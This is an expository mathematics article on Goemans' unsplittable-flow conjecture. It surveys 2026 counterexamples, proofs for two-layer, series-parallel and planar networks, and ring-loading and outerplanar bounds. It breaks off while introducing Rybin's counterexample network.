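The same argument works for any convex set of permitted errors that includes zero error, and Swamy and colleagues also apply it to routing on rings. But it gives nothing useful when applied to the 1999 theorem. If the rounding step has no lower limits, the proof needs a first step with no upper limits, so y* may overload an arc by any amount.

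### The version with costs falls, then the version without

Rybin's network has no directed cycles, so in July 2026 it disproved the two-sided conjecture with costs as well as Goemans' conjecture. It did not affect the version without costs. The fractional flow in his example costs 58, and the cheapest unsplittable flow within the upper limits costs 60. One can check from the loads Ge and colleagues list that a flow of cost 60 also respects the lower limits. Because d_max is 15, only one arc has a lower limit above zero, and it carries 24 in the fractional flow and 25 in the unsplittable one.

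This network could not have refuted the version without costs, because Traub and colleagues had already proved that version for all networks that can be drawn without crossing arcs. *Independence-System Realisations in Single-Source Unsplittable Flow* points out that this network is one of them.

A few weeks later, in August, Bérczi, Liu and colleagues (2026) disproved the version without costs in *Weighted Equitability and Matroid-Constrained Discrepancy*, using a family of networks as counterexamples. In the smallest network, d_max is 32, and every unsplittable flow changes the load on some arc by at least 33.

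This network consists of four identical parts, which the paper calls gadgets, and five central terminals with a demand of 32 units each. Each gadget has three terminals of its own, with demands of 32, 22 and 32. A left route and a right route to the central terminals pass through each gadget. The fractional flow sends 20 units of the central terminals' demand along each of these eight routes.

Suppose some unsplittable flow changed every load by at most 32. No route could then carry two central shipments, because this would put 64 units on an arc with a fractional load of 20. As there are five central shipments and only four gadgets, some gadget must have a central shipment on both of its routes. Each of the gadget's own three shipments must also go left or right:

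- By symmetry, we can assume that the shipment of 22 goes left.
- If the shipment of 32 next to it on the right also went left, an arc with a fractional load of 53 would carry 32 + 32 + 22 = 86, which is 33 too many. So this shipment goes right.
- If the other shipment of 32 went left, an arc on the right with a fractional load of 33 would be empty. So it must go right too.
- But now an arc on the right with a fractional load of 63 carries three shipments of 32, or 96 units, which is again 33 too many.

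The third step uses a lower limit and the others use upper limits, so the example is consistent with both one-sided theorems. Larger versions with k gadgets force a change of at least (9/8 − 3/(8k))·d_max, which approaches 1.125·d_max as k grows.

Bérczi and colleagues also disproved the weighted carpool conjecture, which refutes the two-sided conjecture a second time. Their smallest example has 13 people and 24 days, with two possible drivers each day. The largest weight is 43, but at some point somebody must be ahead or behind by at least 44. The days form four blocks of six, and one person takes part in every block. In each block, this person owes 54 units of driving and has two chances to drive, each worth 43. If they take both chances in any block, someone else in that block ends up ahead or behind by at least 44. If they take at most one in every block, they fall at least 11 further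 behind each time, and so at least 44 behind after four blocks. With more blocks, the unavoidable deviation approaches 1.1·d_max.

AI models found both counterexamples, which the researchers then simplified. The researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Pro and Opus 5. They also report that Angus Muffatti, with help from AI, disproved another conjecture by Liu and Reis, about a version of the chairman problem in which a year's weight may differ from state to state.

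### Larger errors, schedules and matroids

These counterexamples only rule out an error of exactly d_max. Bérczi and colleagues ask whether 2·d_max is always enough. The theorem of Swamy and colleagues now starts from a false assumption, but their method works for any multiple of d_max. If the loads can always be kept within C·d_max of x when cost is ignored, they can also be kept within 2C·d_max at no extra cost. So if 2·d_max is always enough, a version of Goemans' conjecture holds with an allowance of 4·d_max.

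It would also settle a scheduling question. Suppose jobs arrive over time, each can run only on certain machines, and we want to minimise the longest time any job spends between arrival and completion. Lars Rohwedder observed that one can round a fractional schedule using the carpool network, with machines as people and jobs as days. The work a machine receives between two dates is the difference of two arc loads, so an error of at most C·d_max on each arc increases that work by at most 2C·d_max. Any schedule needs at least d_max for the longest job, so the rounded schedule is within a factor of 1 + 2C of the best. The two-sided conjecture would have given a factor of 3, and C = 2 would give 5, provided there is a fast algorithm to find the flow. The best known factor grows with √(log n) for n jobs.

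Bérczi and colleagues place the carpool problem in a wider family of questions about discrepancy, the study of how closely whole choices can follow fractional ones. They work with matroids, structures that specify which sets of elements count as independent. The largest independent sets are called bases. For example, the spanning trees of a connected network are the bases of a matroid on its links. The researchers conjecture that, for some constant C, any fractional basis can be rounded to an actual basis so that, as we go through the elements in a fixed order, the total weight chosen so far always differs from the fractional total by at most C times the largest weight.

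Assigning each job to a machine is a special case in which each basis contains exactly one job-machine pair per job. If we list the pairs machine by machine, the first t jobs on a given machine form an unbroken stretch of the list. The error on a stretch is the difference between the errors at its two ends, so the conjecture would keep the error on every machine within 2C times the largest weight. This covers the carpool problem, and even the case where a job's weight depends on the machine. Bansal, Rohwedder and Svensson had shown that this last case is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to the problem of choosing plus or minus signs for a sequence of vectors, each with at most two nonzero entries, so that all the running totals stay small.

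For general matroids, Bérczi and colleagues prove a bound that grows with log n, where n is now the number of elements, and their rounding does not increase the cost. They also prove the conjecture with C = 1 when all weights are 0 or 1, and when every set of a given size is a basis.

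## For which network shapes was the conjecture proved, or nearly proved?

Skutella's proof of Goemans' conjecture required demands that divide one another. Other proofs allow any demands but restrict the shape of the network. Before the counterexample appeared, mathematicians had proved the full conjecture for two-layer scheduling networks and series-parallel networks. For planar networks, they had shown only that the cost can be preserved with an allowance of 2d_max.

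### Scheduling with bins

In a two-layer scheduling network, an arc from a machine to a job carries only that job, so its load never exceeds d_max, and only the arcs into the machines could violate the conjecture's bound. A fractional flow gives machine i a share x_ij of job j, and the shares of each job add up to 1. Shmoys and Tardos use these shares to assign each job to a single machine, by a method that Cho and Wein explain in terms of bins.

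For each machine, we list the jobs it does a share of, from longest to shortest. We pack the shares into bins of size 1 in this order. If a share doesn't fit in the current bin, we fill that bin and put the rest of the share in the next one. All of a machine's bins are then full, except perhaps the last. A job's length affects only its place in the order, so half of any job fills half a bin.

Suppose five jobs take 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 hours, and machines A and B each do half of every job. Each machine then works for 10 hours. On each machine, the first bin holds halves of the 6-hour and 5-hour jobs, the second holds halves of the 4-hour and 3-hour jobs, and the third holds half of the 2-hour job.

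Each job must now go into one of the bins that contain a share of it, with at most one job per bin. This is a bipartite matching, a pairing between two groups in which each member has at most one partner. The shares already give a fractional solution, because each job spreads one unit over its bins and no bin receives more than one unit. Every job counts as one unit here, whatever its length, so the demands are equal and the integrality theorem applies. It gives a matching that costs no more than the fractional flow and puts each job on a single machine.

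In the example, one machine gets the 6-hour job and the other gets the 5-hour job. The 4-hour and 3-hour jobs also go to different machines, and the 2-hour job can go to either. The costs determine which of these assignments the method picks. A machine's total can range from 5 + 3 = 8 hours to 6 + 4 + 2 = 12 hours.

The sorting limits how much a machine's load can rise. The job from a machine's second bin is no longer than any job in the first bin, and the first bin is full, so the work in the first bin takes at least as long as that job. In the same way, the job from the third bin takes no longer than the work in the second, and so on. So all the machine's jobs except the one from the first bin fit within its fractional load, and that one job adds at most d_max.

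The bins also limit how far a load can fall. The strong form of the integrality theorem lets us choose the matching so that every full bin receives a job. This job takes at least as long as all the work in the next bin, so the machine's load falls by at most the work in its first bin, which is at most d_max. Two-layer networks therefore satisfy the two-sided conjecture, even with costs.

### Why the method failed with a third layer

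Cho and Wein tried to extend this proof in a final project for a course at MIT. Their networks have one more row of vertices between the source and the terminals, so each path has two arcs that other shipments may share. They set up bins for both arcs, and each terminal has to choose a path and one bin on each of the two arcs. They call this combination a fork.

For matchings, there is always a whole solution as cheap as the best fractional one, but this isn't true for forks. In Cho and Wein's example, terminal t_1 has a cheap path and a very expensive one. Terminal t_2 has three paths, each of which shares a bin with t_1's cheap path. If both terminals must choose a single path, t_1 has to take the expensive one. But if t_2 may send a third of its demand along each of its paths, t_1 can send a third of its own along the cheap path, which lowers the cost substantially. The example is an abstract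 arrangement of bins that doesn't come from a flow network, so it left some hope that the approach would work for flow networks.

Before filling the bins, the method must decide which terminal's goods are on which arc. It then sends each shipment only over arcs that already carried some of it. Cho and Wein also proved that no method with this restriction can work for all networks, even if costs don't matter. They add that Goemans already knew this but, as far as they could tell, had not published it.

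Their proof uses two terminals, t_1 and t_2, with a demand of 1 each. The fractional flow splits each demand equally over three arc-disjoint paths, but every path to t_1 shares an arc with every path to t_2. No arc carries more than 2/3, so the limit on each arc is at most 2/3 + 1, which is less than 2. Sending both demands through the same arc would therefore exceed its limit, and this is unavoidable if each demand must use one of its own three paths.

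The Dinitz-Garg-Goemans theorem still guarantees an unsplittable flow within the limits, but at least one shipment in that flow must use an arc that had carried only the other terminal's goods. Restricting each shipment to arcs that had carried its own goods is harmless in two-layer networks, because each job has its own arcs and their loads already determine how much of the job each machine does. A proof for more general networks must allow goods to be exchanged between shipments.

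### Series-parallel networks

Majthoub Almoghrabi and colleagues found such a proof for series-parallel networks. A network of this kind has a start and an end. The smallest is a single arc, and one forms larger ones by joining two of them end to end (in series) or side by side (in parallel). For these networks, they proved that every fractional flow x is a convex combination of unsplittable flows with

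x(a) − d_max < y(a) < x(a) + d_max on every arc a.

This theorem is the two-sided conjecture with costs, and with strict inequalities. An efficient algorithm can find the flows. The theorem holds even if each shipment has its own source and destination. Majthoub Almoghrabi and colleagues describe it as the first proof of Goemans' conjecture for a non-trivial class of networks, although the 1993 scheduling result had already covered two-layer networks.

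With several sources, even a fractional flow is harder to find, because the cut condition no longer guarantees that one fits. Majthoub Almoghrabi and colleagues give a series-parallel network with two shipments of size 1 that satisfies the condition but has no fractional flow within its capacities. They solve the problem by subdividing the shipments so that they can use an ordinary flow computation, which doesn't distinguish between them. Their reduction also extends the strong form of the integrality theorem to the total loads of such flows.

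To make the flow unsplittable, the proof takes the network apart in the reverse order of its construction. This gives a tree with the whole network at the root and single arcs as the leaves, where each branching undoes one join. For each component, the proof records the share of each shipment that passes through it, counting the share as 1 if the shipment starts or ends inside. A shipment that crosses two components joined end to end has the same share in each, while its shares in two components joined side by side add up to its share in the combined component. A shipment can therefore split only where components are joined side by side.

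The proof needs the series-parallel structure here. All goods that cross a component enter at its start and leave at its end. If two shipments cross components that lie side by side, we can swap equal amounts of them between the components without changing any load, and both shipments can still reach their destinations. In other networks, two branches may lead to different places, so a shipment moved to another branch may be unable to reach its destination.

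Such exchanges can make any flow "almost unsplittable", meaning that at most two shipments pass only partly through any one component. For two side-by-side components, we line up the shipments that cross them in a row and cut the row where the first component has its full load. Everything before the cut goes through the first component, and the rest goes through the second. Each stretch of the row has only two ends, so at most two of its shipments are incomplete.

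Majthoub Almoghrabi and colleagues illustrate this with eight shipments from s to t, of sizes 1, 2, 1, 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1. Arc e_1 leads from s to a vertex v, arcs e_2, e_3 and e_4 run in parallel from v to t, and e_5 and e_6 lead directly from s to t. The shipments fill the arcs in order:

- e_2 carries shipment 1 and 1.25 units of shipment 2.
- e_3 carries the other 0.75 units of shipment 2, all of shipment 3 and half of shipment 4.
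- e_4 carries the rest of shipment 4, all of shipment 5 and 0.5 units of shipment 6.
- e_5 carries the other 1.5 units of shipment 6 and half of shipment 7.
- e_6 carries the rest of shipment 7 and all of shipment 8.

Each split shipment must now be assigned a single route. For any arc, at most two of these shipments could still either use it or avoid it, so no choice of routes changes the arc's load by as much as 2d_max. Reducing this bound to d_max is the harder part of the proof, because the choices have to be coordinated.

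In the example, d_max is 2. If neither shipment 6 nor shipment 7 used e_5, its load would fall from 2 to 0. If shipments 4 and 6 both used e_4, its load would rise from 2 to 4. The theorem requires changes of less than 2, so it rules out both cases. So whenever shipment 6 uses e_4, shipment 4 must use e_3 and shipment 7 must use e_5, as in the first of the four unsplittable flows in the table. All four flows stay within the limits, and their weighted average is x.

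| Arc | x | Flow 1, weight 2/8 | Flow 2, weight 2/8 | Flow 3, weight 1/8 | Flow 4, weight 3/8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e_1 | 6.5 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| e_2 | 2.25 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| e_3 | 2.25 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| e_4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| e_5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| e_6 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The theorem is only about total loads. The average of the unsplittable flows has the same total on each arc as x, but it may consist of different shipments.

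### Planar networks without costs

A planar network is one that can be drawn on paper without any arcs crossing. Planar networks include all series-parallel networks and many others. Traub and colleagues proved the two-sided conjecture without costs for planar networks with a single source and no directed cycles. They showed that for every fractional flow x in such a network, there is an unsplittable flow whose load on each arc a is within d_max of x(a).

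Their proof splits x into paths that start at s and do not cross. At each vertex, we find an incoming arc followed counterclockwise by an outgoing arc. We send as much flow as possible from the first to the second, which uses up at least one of them, and repeat with the remaining flow. Because we only join neighbouring arcs, the paths may touch but do not cross. Naves, Poremba and Shepherd point out that algorithms for some planar networks with several sources also rely on uncrossed flows.

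We then number the paths counterclockwise in the order in which they leave s. This numbering has two useful properties.

First, the paths to different terminals do not interleave. Suppose paths 1 and 3 lead to t_1. They form a closed loop. Paths 2 and 4 start on different sides of this loop and cannot cross it, so they cannot both lead to t_2.

Second, we can compare an arc's load in the fractional flow with its load in any unsplittable flow by adding up the flow on an unbroken stretch of the numbering, which may wrap around from the last path to the first. The stretch runs between the two outermost paths that use the arc. Any path that starts between them either uses the arc too or ends at a terminal that they enclose. In the second case, the stretch contains every path to that terminal, so the terminal adds its full demand to the stretch in both flows and doesn't affect the difference.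 In a six-path example by Traub and colleagues, only paths 1 and 4 use a certain arc. Paths 5 and 6 lead to a terminal enclosed by these two, so the stretch is 4, 5, 6, 1.

After this step we no longer need the drawing, only a numbered list of paths, each with a terminal and an amount of flow. This leaves a discrepancy problem: we have to choose one path for each terminal so that, on every run of consecutive paths in the list, the total demand on the chosen paths differs from the total fractional flow on that run by at most d_max.

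Traub and colleagues solve it by going through the list once. Let D be the fractional total so far minus the chosen total so far. It is enough to keep D between −d_max/2 and d_max/2 throughout, because the error on a stretch is the difference between two values of D. If a stretch wraps around, the remaining paths form an ordinary stretch with an error of the same size. The rules are:

1. If the terminal already has a path, skip this one.
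2. If this is the terminal's last path and it has none yet, choose it.
3. Otherwise, choose the path if D stays at or above −d_max/2, and skip it if not.

Suppose three terminals have demands of 4, 2 and 3, and each demand is split equally between two paths. Then d_max is 4, and D must stay between −2 and 2.

| Path | Demand of its terminal | Fractional flow | Decision | D afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
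| 1 | 4 | 2 | choose | −2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | skip | −1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | choose (last path) | −2 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.5 | skip | −0.5 |
| 5 | 3 | 1.5 | choose (last path) | −2 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | skip (already has a path) | 0 |

Rule 3 is safe because the values of D after choosing a path and after skipping it differ by at most d_max. So if choosing the path would take D below −d_max/2, skipping it leaves D at d_max/2 or less.

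The first two rules leave no choice, but they still keep D in range because the paths don't interleave. If a terminal has a path between two paths of another terminal, then all its paths lie between those two, so it adds the same amount to both totals. When rule 2 applies, the current terminal has contributed its full demand to both totals, so D returns to its value before that terminal's first path. In the table, this happens at paths 3 and 5. When rule 1 applies, D lies between its value just after the terminal's chosen path and its value before the terminal's first path, both of which were in range.

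### How the factor of 2 comes in with costs

The rules above ignore costs. But if every terminal has exactly two paths with half of its demand on each, as in the example, we can keep the cost down by also considering the opposite selection. The rules chose paths 1, 3 and 5, so the opposite selection is paths 2, 4 and 6. Switching to it reverses the sign of D everywhere, so all errors keep their size. The fractional flow is the average of the two selections, so at least one of them costs no more than the fractional flow.

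Traub and colleagues reduce the general case to this one by rounding the shares in stages. They first adjust the shares slightly, without raising the cost, so that all are multiples of 1/2^k for some large k. A terminal's shares add up to 1, so an even number of them are odd multiples of 1/2^k. They group these shares into neighbouring pairs, in which one share must rise by 1/2^k and the other fall by the same amount. Deciding which one rises is the same kind of problem as choosing between two half-shares, so the same method solves it without raising the cost. All shares are then multiples of 1/2^(k−1), and the next stage begins.

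For a terminal with four paths, the shares might change as follows:

(3/8, 1/8, 1/4, 1/4) → (1/2, 0, 1/4, 1/4) → (1/2, 0, 1/2, 0) → (1, 0, 0, 0).

If all shares are multiples of 1/8, a terminal can have at most eight paths. Each later stage halves that limit, to four, then two, then one.

The last stage can change D by d_max/2, the one before it by d_max/4, the one before that by d_max/8, and so on. D can therefore reach d_max, twice as much as without costs. The error on a stretch is the difference between two values of D, so it can be as large as 2d_max. The resulting unsplittable flow costs no more than x, and its load on every arc a is within 2d_max of x(a).

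The two-step method of Swamy and colleagues from the previous section gives a shorter proof of the same bound. A planar network stays planar when its empty arcs are deleted, so the planar theorem without costs can serve as the second step.

If only the upper limits matter, the result also holds for planar networks with directed cycles, because one can remove the circulating flow first. So a version of Goemans' conjecture with an allowance of 2d_max is true for every planar network.

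Traub and colleagues looked for ways to reduce 2d_max to d_max and found that two natural ones fail. One is to keep D within d_max/2 even with costs, which is not always possible. Suppose a single demand of 1 sends a share of 0.01 along a free path and 0.99 along a path that costs 1 per unit. The fractional flow costs 0.99 and the second path would cost 1, so the shipment has to take the free path. If the free path comes first in the list, D is then −0.99, almost twice as far from zero as allowed.

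Traub and colleagues show that the error on every stretch cannot always be kept within d_max/2, even when all shares are one half. Such a bound would have limited the error to d_max after the doubling from the stages. Their counterexample has six paths for three terminals. Paths 1 and 6 serve a demand of 2, paths 2 and 5 a demand of 1, and paths 3 and 4 another demand of 2. Here d_max/2 is 1, but every selection has an error of at least 1.5 on some stretch. For example, if we choose paths 1, 2 and 4, the first two paths carry 3 units instead of 1.5.

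These examples left open whether some other approach could reach d_max. None could have, because Rybin's counterexample is planar.

### Networks on surfaces with handles

Ramos and colleagues list the 2026 journal version of the planar work under the title *Single-source unsplittable flows in planar and bounded-genus graphs*. The genus of a network is the smallest number of handles a surface must have so that the network can be drawn on it without crossings. Planar networks have genus 0. A network has genus 1 if it is not planar but can be drawn without crossings on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut.

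The planar argument does not carry over directly to such surfaces. In the plane, two paths from s to the same terminal form a loop with an inside and an outside. On a torus, a loop that runs through the hole or around it doesn't divide the surface into two parts. Two paths to t_1 can form a loop through the hole while two paths to t_2 form a loop around it, with the loops meeting only at s. The four paths then leave s in alternating order. When paths alternate like this, the terminals between two paths no longer cancel out, and rules 1 and 2 may push D out of range.

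### The bounds compared

For each shape, the table lists how far a load may rise above or fall below its value in the fractional flow. None of the networks in the table has a directed cycle.

| Network shape | Allowance | Cost preserved | Limit on how far a load may fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer scheduling networks | d_max | yes | d_max |
| Series-parallel, including several sources | less than d_max | yes | less than d_max |
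| Planar, single source | d_max | no | d_max |
| Planar, single source | 2d_max | yes | 2d_max |

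## What happens with several sources, or several paths per demand?

Most of the proofs so far rely on everything in the network coming from s. When the goods of two terminals meet at a vertex, they can trade places, because it doesn't matter which of them came by which route. With several sources this doesn't work, since a terminal needs goods from its own source.

Even two sources make the problem much harder. Skutella cites a proof by Kolliopoulos and Stein that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm for two sources can guarantee a congestion below twice the smallest possible. Two shipments of size 1 are enough to show this, one from s_1 to t_1 and the other from s_2 to t_2, in a directed network where every capacity is 1. The smallest possible congestion is 1 if the shipments can take paths that share no arc, and 2 otherwise, because some arc must then carry both. Deciding which case holds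 is NP-hard, and an algorithm with a guarantee below 2 would decide it. With one source, the same question is easy because the demands are equal.

The guarantees also get worse as sources are added. Skutella credits Asano with an algorithm for k sources that comes within a factor of k + 2 of the best congestion, at up to twice the budget. Researchers have obtained an allowance of a fixed multiple of d_max only by restricting the shape of the network. The simplest shape they studied is a ring.

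### Demands on a ring

In the ring loading problem, the network is a single cycle of two-way links and each demand joins two of its vertices, so a shipment can only go clockwise or anticlockwise. The problem comes from the planning of fibre-optic networks in the early 1990s. Cosares and Saniee named it and proved it NP-hard by a reduction from Partition.

A ring with vertices 1, 2, 3 and 4 has a demand of 2 between 1 and 3 and another demand of 2 between 2 and 4. If each demand sends half its goods each way, every link carries 2. If each demand must use a single path, the two paths share exactly one link, whichever way they go. That link carries 4, which exceeds its fractional load by d_max = 2.

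Let α be the smallest number such that any fractional routing on any ring can be made unsplittable without adding more than α·d_max to any load. The four-vertex ring shows that α is at least 1. Schrijver, Seymour and Winkler proved in 1998 that α lies between 1.01 and 1.5. Skutella (2014), in *A note on the ring loading problem*, narrowed the range to between 1.1 and 19/14 (about 1.36). Däubel (2019), in *An Improved Upper Bound for the Ring Loading Problem*, lowered the upper bound to 1.3.

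### Why 1.5 is enough

Two demands are parallel if they can travel along paths that share no link. If both are split, we can shift flow onto these two paths at the same rate until one demand is unsplit, without raising the load on any link. We repeat this and set the unsplit demands aside until every two remaining demands cross. We can also merge the two links at any vertex where no demand ends. This leaves m demands on a ring of 2m vertices, where demand i joins vertex i to the opposite vertex i + m and sends u_i clockwise and v_i anticlockwise.

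Let z_i be v_i if we send the whole of demand i clockwise, and −u_i if we send it anticlockwise. The load on the link between vertices k and k + 1 then changes by

(z_1 + … + z_k) − (z_(k+1) + … + z_m),

and the load on the opposite link changes by the same amount in the other direction.

We can picture the choices as a walk on a number line that starts at x, moves by z_1, then z_2, and so on, and ends at y. If p is the position after k steps, the expression above equals 2p − x − y.

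The walk can always stay between 0 and d_max because the two possible results of a step differ by at most d_max, as with the running total D in the planar proof. If we start at x = d_max/2, then x + y lies between 0.5·d_max and 1.5·d_max, while 2p lies between 0 and 2·d_max. So no load changes by more than 1.5·d_max.

If the walk ended at d_max − x, no load would change by more than d_max, but we have little control over where it ends. Skutella therefore runs several walks from different starting points. If two of them come close to each other at some step, he follows the first walk up to that step and the second from there on, which gives a new combination of start and end.

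Däubel chooses the starting points better, and his bound depends on the demand closest in size to d_max/2. This demand is δ·d_max or (1 − δ)·d_max for some δ at most 1/2. Skutella had already shown that an allowance of (3/2 − δ/2)·d_max is enough, and Däubel proves that (7/6 + δ/3)·d_max is also enough. Däubel's bound is smaller when δ is below 2/5 and larger when δ is above it. At δ = 2/5 both equal 1.3·d_max, so the smaller of the two is never more than that.

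### A ring that needs 1.1

Schrijver and colleagues believed that the best unsplittable routing never exceeds the maximum load of the best fractional one by more than d_max. They wrote that they guaranteed it "even though the mathematics refuses to cooperate". Skutella disproved this, starting from a ring with 16 vertices, eight crossing demands and d_max = 10:

| Demand | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
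|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clockwise, u_i | 4 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Anticlockwise, v_i | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 2 |

For each demand, u_i and v_i are both even or both odd, so the direction we choose doesn't affect whether z_i is odd. The u_i add up to 33, so every load changes by an odd number. No load can change by exactly 10, so a routing that stays within d_max would have to keep every change to 9 or less.

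Such a routing would have very little room. If we shift its walk so that x + y = 9, every position must be a whole number from 0 to 9. Four of the demands have size 10, and for these only one of the two moves ever stays in range. A walk that starts at 2, for example, has no choice at any step. It visits 8, 4, 8, 6, 9, 8 and 1 and ends at 3, but it would have to end at 7. The other starting points fail too:

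| Start | Possible ends | Required end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 9 |
| 1 | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 5, 9 | 3 |
| 7 | 6 | 2 |
| 8 | 3, 5, 7, 9 | 1 |
| 9 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 0 |

So each of the 256 unsplittable routings adds at least 11 to some load. Skutella found the ring by having a computer try several hundred million candidates with the same pattern of odd and even numbers, only two of which forced an increase of 11.

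The fractional routing in this ring is not the best one, so the ring alone did not refute the 1998 guarantee. Skutella added short demands between nearby vertices to even out the loads. In the resulting ring with 18 demands, the best fractional routing has a maximum load of 39 and the best unsplittable routing has one of 50. Däubel later showed that a similar extension works for every such ring. The 1998 paper contained a ring that forces an increase of 1.01·d_max, so Schrijver and colleagues had implicitly found a counterexample to their own guarantee.

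For smaller rings, Däubel's computations show that an allowance of d_max is enough when at most six demands are split, up to a numerical error of a few millionths. With seven split demands, the worst case needs 19/18 d_max. Skutella conjectured that α is exactly 1.1. Däubel spent many hours looking for a worse ring, found none, and was inclined to agree.

With costs, the best known allowance is 13/5·d_max, twice Däubel's. Swamy and colleagues used their two-step method to prove in 2025 that this is enough to preserve the cost. The method needs lower limits as well as upper ones, and for crossing demands on a ring, the upper limits imply the lower ones. Each demand uses exactly one of any two opposite links, so the loads on those links add up to the total demand. If one load rises by at most 1.3·d_max, the opposite one falls by at most that much.

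### Rings with chords

A network is outerplanar if it can be drawn without crossings so that every vertex lies on the outer boundary. Rings are outerplanar, and so are rings with chords that don't cross. In any outerplanar network, the cut condition guarantees a fractional flow, whichever vertices the demands connect.

Shapley and Shmoys gave the first allowance for outerplanar networks, which grows with the logarithm of the number of regions in the drawing. Alemán Espinosa and Kumar (2025), in *Unsplittable Multicommodity Flows in Outerplanar Graphs*, replaced it with a constant, 2α + 1, which is at most 3.6 because Däubel's bound puts α at no more than 1.3. Alemán Espinosa and Schlomberg (2026), in *Pinning on Tight Cuts*, lowered the allowance to 2 and proved that nothing below 4/3 is enough. Since 4/3 is greater than α, outerplanar networks need a larger allowance than rings.

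Their algorithm starts from a tight cut, which divides the vertices into two sides so that the links between them have just enough capacity for the demands that must cross. A demand with both ends on the same side then never uses these links. The algorithm proceeds in two steps:

1. Set aside the demands inside one side, replace the links there by a single path along the boundary, and make the remaining demands unsplittable. This fixes where each shipment enters and leaves that side.
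2. Restore the original links on that side, and route the missing pieces of these shipments together with the demands set aside.

Each step is a smaller problem of the same kind, and after enough repetitions almost only rings are left. The first step may overload the boundary path by up to 1.5·d_max. The second adds at most 0.5·d_max on the inner links that absorb this overload, for a total of at most 2·d_max. For this bound, Alemán Espinosa and Schlomberg need the 1998 ring algorithm instead of Däubel's. In a walk that starts at d_max/2, one link of our choice changes by only y − x, which is at most d_max/2.

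The lower bound builds on the four-vertex ring. Its simplest version has a central ring with two crossing demands of size 1, whose ends divide the ring into four stretches. Each stretch shares one link with a side ring, which has three crossing demands of its own, of sizes 1, 0.5 and 1. A fractional flow fits exactly within the capacities, but every unsplittable flow overloads some link by at least 1.25:

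- If the two large demands of a side ring go round it in opposite directions, they share two neighbouring links of capacity 1.25. The small demand must use one of these, which then carries 2.5.
- If both go round the far side, away from the central ring, a link of capacity 0.75 carries 2.
- So both must go towards the central ring, in all four side rings. The two central demands overlap on some stretch. If both use its shared link, that link carries 4 but has capacity 2.75. If one of them makes a detour through the side ring, it meets the two large demands there on a link of capacity 1.75, which then carries 3.
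- If a side ring's demand avoids the shared link on that stretch by going round the central ring, a link of capacity 1 carries at least 2.5.

Replacing each side ring by a longer chain of rings brings the overload as close to 4/3 as one likes.

Alemán Espinosa and Schlomberg describe outerplanar networks as the only known nontrivial class where a constant allowance works for every set of demands. Other results restrict the demands or weaken the bound. If adding a link for each demand keeps the network planar, an allowance of 2·d_max is enough and 1.5·d_max is necessary. For undirected series-parallel networks, the known bound is twice the capacity plus 7.2·d_max. The directed series-parallel theorem from the previous section gives an allowance of d_max with several sources, but it doesn't apply to undirected networks.

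### Several paths per demand

Another way to relax the problem is to allow k-splittable flows, which send each demand along at most k paths. A 1-splittable flow is unsplittable, and the limit has no effect once k is at least the number of arcs. Baier, Köhler and Skutella (2005) showed in *The k-Splittable Flow Problem* that finding such a flow can be NP-hard even for a single demand, although fractional and unsplittable flows are easy to find in that case.

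For a single source with costs, Kolliopoulos proved that two paths per demand are enough to reach a congestion of 2 within the budget. Suppose that a fractional flow fits, that the smallest capacity is 1 and that no demand exceeds 1. His algorithm finds a 2-splittable flow that costs no more than the fractional flow and puts at most

(4/3)·cap(a) + 2/3

on each arc a, which is never more than 2·cap(a).

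Cutting each demand in half and applying Skutella's algorithm would give only a factor of 2.5. Kolliopoulos instead cuts each demand into two unequal pieces whose sizes are powers of 1/2. A demand of 0.7, for example, becomes 0.5 and 0.125. He removes the surplus of 0.075 from the most expensive paths, as Skutella does, and routes the pieces with the algorithm for demands that divide one another. The two pieces make up at least three quarters of the demand, so restoring the full demand enlarges them by a factor of at most 4/3.

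*Single-source k-splittable min-cost flows* (Salazar and Skutella, 2009) gives an approximation result with costs for any number k of paths per demand, and cites the open question about unsplittable flows with costs as its motivation. *Flows on Few Paths* (2006) limits both the number of paths and the amount of flow on each, and reduces two versions of that problem to unsplittable flow, losing a constant factor in congestion.

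### What this meant for Goemans' conjecture

Bruce Shepherd had pointed out a "tempting similarity" between the 1998 guarantee for rings and the results and conjecture for a single source. In both cases, an allowance of d_max seemed natural. When the guarantee for rings turned out to be false, Skutella considered whether this affected Goemans' conjecture. He wrote that he had no meaningful answer and saw no reason to doubt the conjecture.

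The counterexample for rings depends on demands that cross, which cannot happen with a single source. Two demands that share an end are parallel, so on a ring with one source we can send every demand but one entirely in one direction without raising any load or the cost. We then send the last demand in whichever direction is cheaper. This adds at most d_max to any load, so Goemans' conjecture holds on such rings. With several sources, this bound can fail on a ring even when costs are ignored, whereas the Dinitz-Garg-Goemans theorem guarantees it for a single source.

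The results on rings showed that a bound of d_max can hold in every small case and pass random tests like those of Schrijver and colleagues, yet still be slightly too low.

The results on two paths per demand were weaker evidence for or against the conjecture. They reach the congestion factor of 2 that Goemans' conjecture would have implied, but only by splitting shipments, and the overload they allow still grows with the capacity. On an arc with room for 100 of the largest shipments, Kolliopoulos's bound allows a load equal to 134 of them, compared with 101 under the conjecture.

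## What is the 2026 counterexample, and why does it work?

Rybin's network has a source s, three junctions u, v and w, and three terminals. Terminals t_1 and t_3 need 15 units each and t_2 needs 10, so d_max is 15. A chain of free arcs runs from s through u and v to w. Every terminal has exactly two routes, a free one that follows the chain and a paid one that leaves it early or bypasses it altogether. The fractional flow x splits each demand between the two:

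| Terminal | Demand | Free route | Units on it | Paid route | Units on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t_1 | 15 | s → u → v → t_1 | 5 | s → t_1 | 10 |
| t_2 | 10 | s → u → v → w → t_2 | 4 | s → t_2 | 6 |
| t_3 | 15 | s → u → v → w → t_3 | 5 | s → u → t_3 | 10 |

This gives the following loads on the nine arcs. Under Goemans' conjecture, each load may rise by 15.

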